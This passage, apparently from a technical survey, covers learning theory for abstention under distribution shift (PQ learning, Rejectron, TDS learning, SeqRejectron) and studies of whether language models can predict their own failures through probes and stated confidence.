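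When P and Q are the same, errors are roughly proportional to *d*/*n*, so ten times as many examples reduce them to about a tenth. In PQ learning, the same increase reduces them only to about a third. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, for some classes, no learner can do better than order √(*d*/*n*), even with unlimited unlabelled inputs from Q.

For example, suppose *d* = 10 and *n* = 100,000. There are 1,000 rare inputs, each with a probability of 1 in 100,000 under P, and Q draws only from these, with equal probability. Ten of them have the answer "yes", and these can be identified only from their labels. About 370 of the rare inputs never appear in the training data, including on average 3.7 of the "yes" inputs. Declining all 370 adds 0.37% to the rejection rate on P, while answering "no" to all of them adds 0.37% to the error rate on Q. If the model declines some and answers "no"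 to the rest, the two increases still add up to 0.37% on average.

The theorem allows a total of 30% for this *d* and *n*, about 80 times as much. The upper and lower bounds depend on *d* and *n* in the same way, apart from large constant and logarithmic factors. Rejectron may therefore do much better in practice than its guarantee.

A second version of the theorem covers an attacker who knows P, *f*, *h* and the algorithm. The attacker starts from *n* test inputs drawn from P and replaces as many as they like with inputs of their choice. In the same numerical case, the model gives wrong answers on at most about 6% of the resulting test set, and the unreplaced inputs it rejects also make up at most about 6% of the set. These bounds are tighter because they cover only this test set, not future inputs.

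### Handwritten letters

Goldwasser and colleagues also ran a small experiment using the simplest form of URejectron, not Rejectron itself. This form amounts to trimming with a single classifier.

The training set had 56,000 images of eight lower-case letters. Each of the two test sets had 48,000 images, half of them new images of the same lower-case letters. In the first test set, the other half were capitals of those letters. In the second, for each letter, an attacker found one image that the model misread and added 3,000 copies of it, each with a tiny change to one pixel.

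In both tests, a suitable threshold gave a low rejection rate on P and a low error rate among the answered test images. For comparison, SelectiveNet, a neural network that learns from the training data alone when to abstain, had an error rate of 0.8% in the test with capitals but 77% in the test with repeated mistakes. A method that fixes S before it receives any test inputs can't detect that one odd image appears thousands of times.

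The result supports the use of unlabelled test inputs more than it supports the theorem. The researchers chose an easy task, and the method abstains on a capital letter because it looks new, whether or not the model could classify it correctly.

### What the guarantee leaves out

A developer who wants answers to hard problems will mostly care about the rejection rate on Q, which PQ learning bounds only indirectly. The rejection rate on Q is at most the rejection rate on P plus the total variation distance between P and Q. If P and Q have disjoint supports, that distance is 1, so the bound allows the model to reject every problem from Q. For example, if Q consists of 80-digit strings, a model that is always right on strings of up to 40 digits and declines all longer ones meets the definition of PQ learning perfectly, even though it answers none of the problems from Q.

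Overlap between P and Q limits how often the model abstains on Q, though the limit is sometimes weak. Inputs that are at most Λ times as likely under Q as under P contribute at most Λ times the rejection rate on P to the rejection rate on Q. For the Q of 40-digit strings, Λ is 40. A rejection rate of 0.5% on P would then allow at most 20% on Q, but the 10% rate from the numerical case gives no limit, because 40 times 10% is more than 100%.

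The error rate in PQ learning, like the one in the basic conformal guarantee, is measured over all inputs. It is not the selective risk, which is the error rate among only the inputs the model answers. If the model answers 5% of inputs from Q and the error rate is 2%, 40% of its answers are wrong.

A developer can correct for this by measuring the model's coverage, which is the fraction of unlabelled inputs from Q that it answers. Dividing the error bound by the coverage gives a bound on the selective risk. With an error bound of 20% and coverage of 50%, up to 40% of the answers may be wrong. With the same error bound and coverage of 20% or less, all of them may be wrong. Guaranteeing a selective risk of 5% at 5% coverage requires an error rate on Q below 0.25%, which would take about a billion labelled examples even with *d* = 10.

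The assumption that the class contains the true rule matters as much as the numbers. Suppose the true rule in the interval example also answers "yes" between 45 and 55. No single interval matches this rule, but one fits the training data perfectly, so the data don't reveal the mismatch. Rejectron would wrongly answer "no" at 50. If Q consisted of inputs near 50, the model would answer all of them incorrectly. A larger class, with rules made of two intervals, would prevent this but also make Rejectron decline more inputs.

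Goldwasser and colleagues analysed a milder failure, in which some rule in the class is wrong on at most a small share η of both P and Q. No learner can then guarantee that the error rate on Q and the rejection rate on P are both below √(η/8). If η is 1%, this limit is 3.5%, regardless of the number of examples. Rejectron comes close to the limit but needs the value of η in advance, and for hard problems that nobody can label, η on Q can only be guessed.

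A developer who expects several kinds of hard problem can cover them all with one run of a PQ learner, using a test sample that mixes equal parts from each kind and from P. The guarantee weakens as the number of parts grows, because an error rate of 1% on a mixture of five parts could be 5% on one of them.

### A fixed cost for abstaining

Rejectron limits errors on Q and rejections on P separately. Kalai and Kanade instead used Chow's fixed penalty α for each abstention and aimed for a low average loss on the test inputs.

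Their method, Min-Max Abstention, considers every rule in the class that fits the training labels. For each possible way of abstaining, it computes the highest loss that could result if one of these rules were the true one. It then chooses the way of abstaining that makes this highest loss as small as possible. The calculation uses only the class, the training data and the test inputs, so it doesn't require knowledge of P, Q or *f*.

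Suppose there are 100 test inputs and α = 0.1. One rule that fits the training data differs from *h* on 20 of the inputs, and 80 other fitting rules each differ from *h* on just one of the remaining inputs, a different one for each rule. If the model answers everything, its loss could be as high as 0.2. If it abstains on the 20, those abstentions add 0.02 and an error elsewhere adds at most 0.01, so the maximum loss is 0.03. Abstaining on everything would give a loss of 0.1. The method abstains on nearly all of the 20 and answers the other 80, even though some fitting rule disagrees with *h* on each of those 80.

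Kalai and Kanade proved that the expected loss is at most

α × (total variation distance) + 2*d* log₂(3*n*)/*n*

With *d* = 10 and *n* = 100,000, the second term is 0.36%. At α = 0.1 and a distance of 0.3, the whole bound is about 3.4%. If P and Q are the same, the bound falls to 0.36%, compared with the 10% and 20% that Rejectron guarantees for the same *d* and *n*.

This doesn't contradict the lower bound for PQ learning. In the case with 1,000 rare inputs, the distance between P and Q is 0.99, so the first term allows a loss of 9.9% at α = 0.1, far more than the unavoidable 0.37%. The method also has no separate requirement to keep rejections on P low.

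Total variation distance can exaggerate the problem. If P is uniform between 0 and 1 and Q is uniform between 0 and 0.5, the distance is 0.5, but no input is more than twice as likely under Q as under P. A sharper form of the bound that accounts for this gives 0.7% instead of 5.4% at α = 0.1.

With disjoint supports, the bound is α plus 0.36%, which is slightly worse than the loss of α from declining everything. The loss also combines errors and abstentions into one figure. At α = 0.1, a loss of 3.4% could mean that the model gave no wrong answers and declined 34% of the inputs, or that it declined none and got 3.4% wrong. The bound applies to the average loss over many draws of the data, so the loss on one test set can be higher.

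### The computing time

Both methods assume a training program that finds the best-fitting rule in the class for any set of labels, including the artificial ones in step 2 of Rejectron. Kalai and Kanade note that this is NP-hard even for simple classes such as disjunctions ("fever or cough or rash"), so no fast method is known that always works. Engineers use neural network training instead, which often finds a good fit but doesn't guarantee the best one. If training misses a rule that differs from *h* on many test inputs, Rejectron stops too early and the error bound no longer holds.

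A better algorithm probably can't remove this obstacle in general. Chandrasekaran and colleagues cite a proof that, with no assumptions about P, PQ learning is equivalent to *reliable agnostic learning*, in which the learner must make almost no mistakes of one kind, such as false alarms, and as few as possible of the other, even if no rule fits the data perfectly. Step 2 has the same form, since *c* must agree with *h* on every training input but should differ from it on as many test inputs as possible. Even for conjunctions ("fever and cough and no rash"), reliable learning is as hard as a long-standing open problem that most experts believe has no efficient solution.

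*Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Goel, Shetty and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by assuming that P has a standard form, such as a Gaussian distribution or random strings of yes/no values, while still allowing any Q. The method compares averages of polynomials on the test inputs with the same averages under P, and removes regions that contain far too many test inputs.

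For example, suppose P is a standard normal distribution, so the average of *x*² is 1. If 10% of the test inputs are at *x* = 10 and the rest come from P, the average of *x*² rises to 10.9. Rejecting every input with *x*² above 9 removes all the inputs at 10 but only 0.27% of those from P.

Removing these regions is enough if each rule in the class lies between two polynomials on every input, with "yes" counted as 1 and "no" as 0. The average squared gap between the polynomials must also be small under P. Because the polynomials enclose the rule on inputs from Q too, the only danger is that the gap is large there, and the filter removes the regions where that happens.

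For rules that split the inputs along a straight boundary, the running time is then about *v* to the power of log(1/ε), where *v* is the number of input variables. Earlier algorithms took time exponential in a power of *v*. But if the labels may be noisy, the exponent becomes about 1/ε⁴, which is 10,000 at ε = 0.1. This counts as efficient in theory because *v* isn't in the exponent, but the algorithm would be too slow to run.

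Iterative Chow Filtering, which Chandrasekaran and colleagues published in May 2026, needs only a small average gap between the two polynomials, not a small average squared gap. For some classes, this allows polynomials of much lower degree. The method first fits a classifier to the training data and then filters the test inputs:

1. Among the inputs that the classifier labels "yes", and separately among those it labels "no", look for a polynomial that has a high average on the accepted test inputs but stays small on average on the training inputs.
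2. If there is none, stop.
3. Otherwise, find a threshold above which the test inputs have at least *R* times as much probability as the training inputs. Reject everything above it and return to step 1.

The rejected regions can't contain more than the whole test distribution, so they contain at most about 1/*R* of P. With *R* = 10, the model abstains on at most about 10% of easy problems. The same reasoning gave the limit of 1/9 for trimming at a score of 0.9.

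The table shows how the running time grows with *v* when the error and rejection rates are fixed.

| Class of rules | Inputs under P | Earlier PQ algorithms | Iterative Chow Filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNF formulas of size *s* | Random yes/no strings | *v* to the power of about √*s* | *v* to the power of about (log *s*)² |
| "Yes" if a quadratic polynomial is positive | Random yes/no strings | Exponential in *v* | Polynomial in *v* |
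| Any combination of a fixed number of straight boundaries | Gaussian and similar | None | Polynomial in *v* |

A DNF formula joins several conjunctions with "or", as in "(fever and cough) or (rash and no fever)". For a formula of size *s* = 1,000,000, √*s* is 1,000 and (ln *s*)² is about 190. This is a large improvement, but still far from practical.

The method also gives a sharper bound when no rule fits perfectly. Suppose the best rule in the class is wrong on 1% of P and 1% of Q. If the model may decline 10% of P, the bound on the error rate on Q is 1% + (1% + 1%)/0.1 = 21%, plus a term that shrinks with more data. If it may decline 20% of P, the 21% falls to 11%. So a small misfit on easy problems can become a large error on hard ones, and declining more easy problems reduces that error.

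All these running times depend on knowing the form of P. Nobody can claim that human-written mathematics problems, or a language model's internal features, follow a Gaussian distribution.

### Accepting or rejecting the whole test set

Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2024), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, studied a simpler kind of abstention, known as TDS learning. The learner again receives labelled inputs from P and unlabelled inputs from Q, but it either rejects the whole test set or accepts it and returns a classifier for every input. It must satisfy two conditions, each with probability at least 1 − δ:

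- *Soundness*: if it accepts, the classifier's error rate on Q is at most ε.
- *Completeness*: if the inputs from Q have the same distribution as those from P, it accepts.

When the learner accepts a batch, its classifier answers every input, so its selective risk equals its error rate, and it can't get a low error rate by answering only a few inputs. However, a few strange inputs can make the learner reject the whole batch.

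One of their algorithms computes the test set's *moments*, which are the averages of single variables and of products of several variables. It rejects the test set if any moment up to a certain degree differs noticeably from its value under P. Otherwise it fits a polynomial to the training data and uses the polynomial's sign as the answer.

Another algorithm, like Rejectron, looks for disagreement between rules. Suppose P is Gaussian and the true boundary is a flat surface through the origin. The training data determine the boundary's direction up to a small angle, so the answer is in doubt only for inputs in the thin wedge between the possible boundaries. The algorithm accepts the test set if few of its inputs fall in that wedge. It can therefore accept a Q concentrated far from the origin, where P almost never produces inputs.

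Certifying a classifier on Q can be much harder than learning it on P. One example is monotone rules, where changing an input variable from "no" to "yes" never changes the answer from "yes" to "no". When the inputs under P are random yes/no strings, ordinary learning takes time roughly exponential in √*v*, but Klivans and colleagues proved that TDS learning takes time exponential in *v*. With 100 variables and ignoring constants, ordinary learning takes 2¹⁰ steps and TDS learning takes 2¹⁰⁰.

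The original moment test could also reject a test set because of a shift much smaller than the permitted error. Goel and colleagues used their filter to build learners that accept whenever the total variation distance between the training and test distributions is at most of order ε. Any PQ learner can also serve as a TDS learner if it rejects the whole test set when it would decline more than a small share of the inputs, and otherwise answers every input. When it answers, its total error is at most the share of inputs it would have answered wrongly as a PQ learner plus the share it would have declined.

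*Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) extended TDS learning to functions that neural networks can compute, with numbers as outputs instead of yes/no answers. If the learner accepts, its error on Q is at most the lowest error that any network in the class achieves on P, plus the lowest combined error that a single network achieves on P and Q, plus ε. For networks with one hidden layer of smooth (sigmoid) units and inputs of limited size, the running time is polynomial in all the relevant parameters.

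The running time is far longer for deeper and more general networks. For one broad class, it is exponential in about *k*^1.5 × 2^(*t*−1)/ε, where *k* is the number of units in the first hidden layer and *t* is the depth. With *k* = 100, *t* = 2 and ε = 0.1, that exponent is about 20,000 before constants. The method also requires that inputs under P not have heavy tails and that there be some limit on how large the correct outputs can be, even on Q.

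The learner fits a polynomial-based model rather than a neural network, and this model performs about as well as the best network in the class would. So a developer who already has a trained network can't use the method to certify that network's answers on hard problems.

### An agent that can stop

Many systems take a series of actions, and each action affects what they encounter next. Goel, Pei and Wang (2026), in *Learning When to Stop*, adapted PQ learning to this setting. Their learner imitates an expert. In the training environment, it is given the situations the expert encountered and the actions the expert took. In the test environment, where actions may have different effects, it is given only the situations. Their example is a self-driving car that learns from fully recorded trips and then drives in new cities, for which the developers have dashcam footage but no steering commands.

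The learner returns a policy for choosing actions and a rule for when to stop. The policy should rarely stop in the training environment. In the test environment, its costs before stopping should be almost as low as the expert's over the same steps.

Running Rejectron separately at every step would be wasteful. Over *H* steps, the error at each step has to be about *H* times smaller, and the number of examples grows with the square of that factor. A task with 100 steps would need about 10,000 times as many demonstrations as a task with one. The new algorithm, SeqRejectron, avoids this by checking whole runs:

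1. Keep every policy in the class that matches all of the expert's recorded actions, and pick one of them to act.
2. Use the expert's unlabelled runs in the test environment to choose a small set of the other policies as *validators*.
3. Follow the acting policy as long as every validator would take the same action, and stop at the first disagreement.

The danger is that the acting policy departs from the expert before any validator disagrees with it. A symmetry argument shows why a few validators are enough. If we draw 19 validators and one challenger at random from the same collection of policies, each of the 20 is equally likely to be the first to disagree with the acting policy on any run. The challenger therefore disagrees before all 19 validators with probability at most 1/20. A theorem from game theory turns this bound into a way of choosing validators that works on average against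 every remaining policy, including the unknown expert.

For policies that always take the same action in the same situation, the number of demonstrations needed grows as 1/ε², as in PQ learning. It doesn't depend on the number of steps if the total penalty for a run is limited and the policy uses the same parameters throughout. Two policies that choose at random may differ slightly at every step without ever clearly disagreeing, so the algorithm adds up these differences and stops when the sum gets too large. Goel and colleagues proved that this case needs at least order 1/ε³ demonstrations, even with a single step, while their general method may need order 1/ε⁵. At ε = 0.1, these are 1,000 and 100,000, before other factors.

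Stopping isn't always safe. A car that stops mid-turn may leave the human driver in trouble, so Goel and colleagues also bound the total cost when the expert takes over after the stop. As in PQ learning, they can limit how often the agent stops in the test environment only if the shift is small. There is an extra penalty because the agent's own actions can steer it into situations where it has to stop.

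SeqRejectron's unlabelled data are harder to get than those for PQ learning, which needs only a sample of the new problems. SeqRejectron needs records of an expert handling the new environment, although the records can leave out the expert's actions. No such records exist for hard tasks that nobody can do yet.

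## Can language models predict which problems they will fail?

The guarantees for abstention assume a known class of rules, and nobody can write down such a class for mathematics or software. A developer can instead look for signs of coming failure in the language model itself, in three ways:

- *Stated confidence before an attempt*: the developer shows the model a problem and asks how likely it is to succeed.
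- *Stated confidence after an attempt*: the model, or another copy of it, reads the finished answer and estimates the probability that it is right.
- *Probes*: the developer trains a small classifier on the model's activations, using its past successes and failures as labels.

Much of this work builds on *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), in which Kadavath and colleagues measured whether models could predict which questions they would answer correctly. They called a model's estimated probability of answering correctly P(IK), for "probability that I know". *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to agents, which work through a task in many steps and use tools such as a command line.

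### Probes that read the model before it answers

*LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) trains probes on a model's activations after the model has read a problem but before it has written anything.

1. The model answers each training problem several times, and a program marks the answers. Smaller models gave 50 answers per problem, and GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, gave five. The label is either the share of correct answers or whether the most common answer is correct.
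2. The researchers record the activations *h* at the markers that end the user's turn and open the model's turn. These markers are the same for every problem, but the activations there depend on all the text before them.
3. They fit weights *w* so that the weighted sum *w* · *h* predicts the label.
4. They try every layer and several marker positions, keep the version that does best on validation problems, and score it once on test problems.

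One of their datasets has about 4,000 competition problems with difficulty scores based on secondary-school students' results. The researchers trained some probes to predict these human scores and others to predict the model's success rate. They measured both by rank correlation, which is 1 if the probe puts the problems in the right order and about 0 if its order is unrelated to the right one. The correlations were 0.83 to 0.87 for human difficulty, but only 0.40 to 0.64 for the model's success rate.

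GPT-OSS-20B's success rates were estimated from only five answers per problem, and this noise lowers its correlation. But the correlation was still only 0.64 for the two smaller models, which gave 50 answers per problem. A simple predictor based on word frequencies reached 0.72 to 0.74 for human difficulty and 0.25 to 0.47 for model success. A problem's wording therefore predicts how hard students will find it better than it predicts whether a particular model will fail. For GPT-OSS-20B, the probe for the model's own success predicted failures better than the human difficulty scores did.

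GPT-OSS-20B has three settings for how much it reasons before answering. At higher settings, it solved more problems, but a linear probe became worse at predicting which ones it would solve.

| Reasoning effort | Problems solved | AUROC of linear probe | AUROC of small neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 86.6% | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Medium | 91.4% | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| High | 92.0% | 0.64 | 0.76 |

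The neural network's AUROC of 0.76 at high effort suggests that the activations still contain the information, but in a form that a weighted sum cannot extract. However, a similar network did much worse than the linear probe at predicting success rates, with a rank correlation of 0.11. The AUROC figures are averages over three test sets, including the 2025 AIME, a school mathematics competition with 30 problems. The model solved 28 of them at high effort, so if the three sets count equally, a third of each figure in the last row depends on how the probes ranked two failures.

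A decline is plausible in any case, because the probe reads the model before the reasoning starts, and the longer the reasoning, the more of what decides the outcome comes later. The coding results fit this pattern too. The probe's AUROC was 0.91 for a small model that solved 14% of the problems, and between 0.67 and 0.71 for GPT-OSS-20B, which solved 77% to 79%. A developer using a strong model on hard problems has to predict the failures that remain after a lot of reasoning, and these seem to be the hardest to predict.

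Reasoning length is a poor substitute for a probe. GPT-OSS-20B wrote longer reasoning on problems that students find hard, even when it could solve them reliably.

#### Choosing between models

Even an imperfect probe can save money. Lugoloobi and colleagues trained one for each of five options, made up of two smaller models and the three settings of GPT-OSS-20B. Their router sends each problem to the option with the highest value of

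predicted probability of success − λ × cost

where λ sets how much cost matters. On MATH, the router matched the 92% accuracy of GPT-OSS-20B at high effort for about 70% less money. On the 2025 AIME it matched the best accuracy at a cost of $1.15 instead of $1.75, a saving of about a third. On the easier GSM8K word problems, it chose a small mathematics model that was as accurate as GPT-OSS-20B at high effort for a seventh of the cost.

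The researchers varied λ to trace a curve of accuracy against cost, and these savings come from points on that curve. Choosing the right point requires problems with known answers. Some errors also do less harm in routing than in abstention. If the probe wrongly sends an easy problem to the expensive model, the user still gets a correct answer, but if a system wrongly abstains, the user gets no answer.

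### From trivia to mathematics

To be useful on hard problems, a probe has to work on questions unlike those it was trained on. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) tested this in *No Answer Needed*, using six open-weight models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They averaged each model's activations over the trivia questions it answered correctly, and separately over those it answered wrongly. The probe is the difference between the two averages, *w* = μ_right − μ_wrong. A new question scores higher the further its activations lie along this direction.

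They compared the probe with the model's stated confidence and with a *text classifier*, whose only input is an embedding of the question from a separate model. They trained the probe and the text classifier only on TriviaQA. The table gives the range of AUROC across the six models.

| Test questions | Probe | Text classifier | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (new questions) | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 | 0.50–0.64 |
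| Birth years of notable people | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Countries of cities | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 | 0.50–0.76 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.57–0.64 | 0.50–0.67 |
| Simple sums | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 | 0.50–0.91 |
| GSM8K word problems | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 | 0.50–0.60 |

On TriviaQA itself, the text classifier beat the probe for five of the six models. The classifier probably learned which kinds of trivia question a model tends to get wrong, which doesn't help with sums. The probe carried over much better to other factual questions and even to sums such as 5 plus 2. On GSM8K, where a model has to work out which sums to do, the probe was close to chance.

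Probes trained on as few as 160 trivia questions worked well on factual questions, but even those trained on tens of thousands were still near chance on GSM8K. Probes trained on GSM8K itself did reasonably well, so the activations did contain information that predicted failure, but in a direction that a developer with only trivia labels could not have found.

### Does a probe see more than the text?

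A probe might succeed just by recognizing difficult questions, which a separate program could do from the text. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, examined this possibility in a small model that runs its 48 layers four times for each token. The model answered artificial logic puzzles with "true", "false" or "unknown".

The probe used the activations from the first 48 tokens of reasoning. Kirin left out responses that had already stated an answer by then, to fix a flaw in an earlier version of the test. In that version, the model had stated the correct conclusion before the probe's cutoff in 56% of the responses checked, so the probe could have been detecting whether a stated answer was correct instead of predicting whether the model would reach one.

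With this precaution, the probe predicted correct answers with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the probabilities the model gave its own tokens. But a language model fine-tuned to read the same visible text reached 0.770, and two facts about the puzzle, the number of proof steps and the length of the prompt, reached 0.686. On a second set of 1,164 mostly harder puzzles, token probabilities combined with six such facts did about as well as the probe (0.681 against 0.683). However, one of the six facts was the correct option, which nobody would know for a new puzzle.

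Kirin compared right and wrong answers to the same puzzle to remove the effect of difficulty. The probe scored the right answer higher in 74% of 73 pairs, so it was detecting more than the difficulty of the question. The text reader did so in about 72%, so most of that extra information was also visible in the text. In most pairs, the model stated the wrong answer sooner than the right one, and the probe did much better on these pairs than on the rest. On GSM8K, the probe was right in only 53% of pairs, which is not clearly better than chance.

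Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found a clear advantage for activations when the questions changed. Their text classifier did well when the kind of question stayed the same, and Kirin trained and tested the text reader on the same kind of puzzle, so the two results are compatible. If a developer has labelled examples of the problems the model will meet, reading the text may be enough, and it also works for models whose activations are not public. Activations seem more valuable when the new problems differ from the labelled ones, although the GSM8K results show that this advantage can disappear.

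Luo, Dahan and Zhu (2026) point out in *What Am I Missing?* that even when a probe can predict a model's failure, the model may not act on the same information.

### Asking the model

Asking a model for its confidence requires no training and no access to its activations. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) uses this method in three experiments with models from Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic.

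**Single tasks.** The researchers asked each model for the probability that it would succeed on each of 1,140 Python programming tasks, and separately had it attempt them. They switched off hidden reasoning because a reasoning model could otherwise have solved the task before giving its estimate. Every model overestimated its success rate. Most could rank the tasks better than chance, but newer and larger models were generally no better at it. Only Anthropic's Claude models showed a trend towards less overconfidence and better ranking.

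**Paid contracts.** The model could accept or decline each of nine programming contracts in a row, earning $1 for each success and losing $1 for each failure. The researchers chose the contracts so that the model could fulfil half of them. Accepting all or none would therefore earn nothing on average, while perfect prediction would earn 50 cents per contract offered. Under Chow's rule, the model should accept a contract only if its chance of success is above 50%, so a model that overestimates its chances accepts too many.

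After each contract it accepted, the model learned whether it had succeeded. By the fifth offer, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half of the contracts, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed, and its profit stayed near zero. Sonnet earned more by declining the contracts it already rated less likely to succeed, although it had not become better at telling which ones it could fulfil.

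The last experiment tested long tasks, using 499 from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems. The researchers asked ten models to re-estimate their chance of success after each use of a tool. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. Only four of the ten models could separate successes from failures significantly better after submitting an answer than after their first step. Models that reasoned at length did no better than the others.

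#### Before and after the attempt

Kaddour and colleagues tested three newer models on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, which require longer changes to software. They asked a second agent built on the same model to estimate the probability of success, either before or after the attempt. In a third version, they told the agent to search the finished solution for bugs before giving its estimate. The table shows the average estimate, with the AUROC in brackets.

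| Model | Before | After | After a bug search | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 70% (0.62) | 73% (0.58) | 61% (0.55) | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99% (0.53) | 77% (0.51) | 62% (0.57) | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 64% (0.64) | 61% (0.55) | 47% (0.64) | 27% |

All three models were slightly worse at ranking the tasks by likelihood of success after seeing a finished solution, although a solution should make prediction easier. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible solution makes the agent more confident. Before attempting one task, the agent identified the main risk and estimated a 45% chance of success. After the attempt, its estimate rose to 82%, but the solution failed. With only 100 tasks, the differences in AUROC may be due to chance, but the overconfidence is far too large to be explained by chance.

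Lower confidence isn't necessarily more informative. When an agent reviewed Claude's work in progress, its average estimate of the chance of success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters. The estimate fell more on tasks that went on to succeed (46 points) than on those that failed (38 points). A developer who stopped the work when confidence dropped would have ended many attempts that were going to succeed.

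Overconfidence by itself is easy to correct if the developer has outcomes from the same kind of task. When Kaddour and colleagues used outcomes to rescale GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates, almost all of the calibration error disappeared. However, rescaling doesn't improve how well the estimates rank tasks.

#### A harder benchmark

*Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) compared models' confidence on two benchmarks of command-line tasks, TBLite and the harder Terminal-Bench 2.1. It tested two small models and GLM-5.2, a much stronger open-weight model. Each model estimated its chances of success from the task description alone. The predicted rates in the table are approximate. Each is the success rate plus the reported overconfidence.

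| Model | Benchmark | Predicted success | Actual success | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | TBLite | 86% | 73% | 13 points |
| | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 77% | 62% | 15 points |
| Tmax-9B | TBLite | 77% | 55% | 22 points |
| | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 56% | 32% | 24 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | TBLite | 80% | 42% | 38 points |
| | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 63% | 22% | 41 points |

All three models were 2 to 3 points more overconfident on the harder benchmark, but the benchmarks have only 100 and 89 tasks, so the increase could easily be chance. The models' predictions also fell, by most of the drop in their actual success rates. Tmax-9B's success rate fell by about 24 points and its predictions by about 22, so it detected that the tasks were harder.

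The estimates were still poor for individual tasks. Qwen3.5-9B gave itself an 88% chance on a task that it failed in all 32 attempts. The *Brier score* measures such errors as the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better. GLM-5.2 scored 0.21 on TBLite, but it would have scored 0.20 or less by stating its true success rate of 73% for every task. The small models scored 0.30 to 0.40, and would have scored at most 0.25 by stating their own true success rates. This method doesn't work for hard problems without labels, because nobody knows a model's true success rate on them.

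Psychologists have found a similar pattern in people, called the *hard-easy effect*. People tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the simplest explanation, that confidence is a noisy guide to accuracy. In the extreme case, someone who cannot judge difficulty at all might report 70% confidence every time. That would be 20 points too low on questions they get right 90% of the time and 30 points too high on those they get right 40% of the time. Confidence that looks right on easy problems can therefore be too high on hard ones, even if the model has not changed.

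### Failure predictors must extrapolate too

A developer who doubts a model's answers to hard problems may train a second system to predict when the model is wrong. This system learns from the model's answers labeled right or wrong, so it can train only on problems that somebody can grade. If only the easy problems can be graded, the second system has to extrapolate from easy problems to hard ones, just like the model it is meant to check. A third system trained to predict the second's failures would have the same limitation, as would any system added after it.

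Rules A and B from the remainder task make this precise. They differ only on strings longer than 40 digits, and a network that is right about an 80-digit string under rule A is wrong about it under rule B. The failure predictor learns from the short strings, where the rules agree, so it gives each long string the same score under either rule. If its scores rank the network's failures above its successes with an AUROC of 0.8 under rule A, the AUROC is 0.2 under rule B. The average over the two rules is 0.5 for every predictor, so the short strings alone can't show that any predictor is better than guessing.

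This doesn't prove that predicting failure is as hard as solving the problem. A teacher can often tell that a student is lost without knowing the answer. If a model's activations look similar whenever it has no working method, a probe could learn that pattern on easy problems and recognize it on hard ones. The trivia probe gives some support for this idea, since it gave especially low scores to questions that a model answered with "I don't know" and worked on several kinds of question it was not trained on. The same pattern may extend to hard problems, but that is an assumption about the model that labels on easy problems can't establish.

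Easy problems also produce few failures to learn from. Kirin had this problem on GSM8K, where 94% of the model's usable answers to 600 problems were right. That left 21 wrong answers in the test data, fewer than the minimum of 30 set in advance. Errors on easy problems are also often slips, so they may not resemble failures on hard problems, where the model may have no method at all.

#### Tests that come close

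Several studies have trained a failure predictor on one set of problems and tested it on a more difficult set, though most changed more than the difficulty. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) gives the most encouraging result. Probes trained to detect errors in isolated sums reached an accuracy of up to 85% on the sums inside a model's solutions to GSM8K problems. The setting is more complex, but the probe still only checks sums, so it would not detect that the model had chosen the wrong sum to do.

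Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues tested their probe on that kind of failure by moving from trivia to GSM8K math problems, and it performed close to chance. Both the subject and the difficulty changed, so the result can't be used to determine how much each contributed. Terven and colleagues tested their selector across datasets of factual questions, and it still did worse than always abstaining.

Training a model to state better probabilities faces the same problem. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) examined RLCR, a form of reinforcement learning that rewards calibrated confidence. The trained model was underconfident on MATH-500, an easier set of mathematics problems. On the harder MinervaMath, its average confidence exceeded its accuracy by 23 points. The gap was 52 points on factual questions from NQ-Open and 29 points on the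 reasoning part of LiveBench. A preparatory round of training on calibrated confidence cut the LiveBench gap to about 8 points. *CALIBER* (2026), which trains a model to state its confidence both before and after reasoning, also reports better calibration on new datasets, including the graduate-level science questions of GPQA. These results show that training can improve calibration on new questions, but measuring the improvement required correct answers to those questions.

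Salem and colleagues tried the most direct approach, setting a confidence threshold on easy questions and applying it to hard ones. The model abstained on every hard question, but this was almost guaranteed because they had sorted the questions into easy and hard by the same score that the threshold used. As they acknowledge, the result is no evidence that the score would catch problems that are hard for some other reason.

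*Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* found that a large gap in difficulty between training and test problems matters for models that solve problems. It may also matter for failure predictors, or they may behave differently because their task is simpler. The competition problems used by Lugoloobi and colleagues already have difficulty scores, so researchers could train a probe on the easiest third and test it on the hardest third. Comparing it with a second probe trained on hard problems would show how much accuracy is lost by training on easy ones. The test would still cover only problems that people have already solved.

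## Do language models abstain when they should, and can training improve it?

Whether a language model should abstain can depend on the question or on the model. If a vet prescribes 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram and the question doesn't give the dog's weight, nobody can work out the dose, so every model should abstain. A hard competition problem has an answer, so a model should abstain only if it is unlikely to find it.

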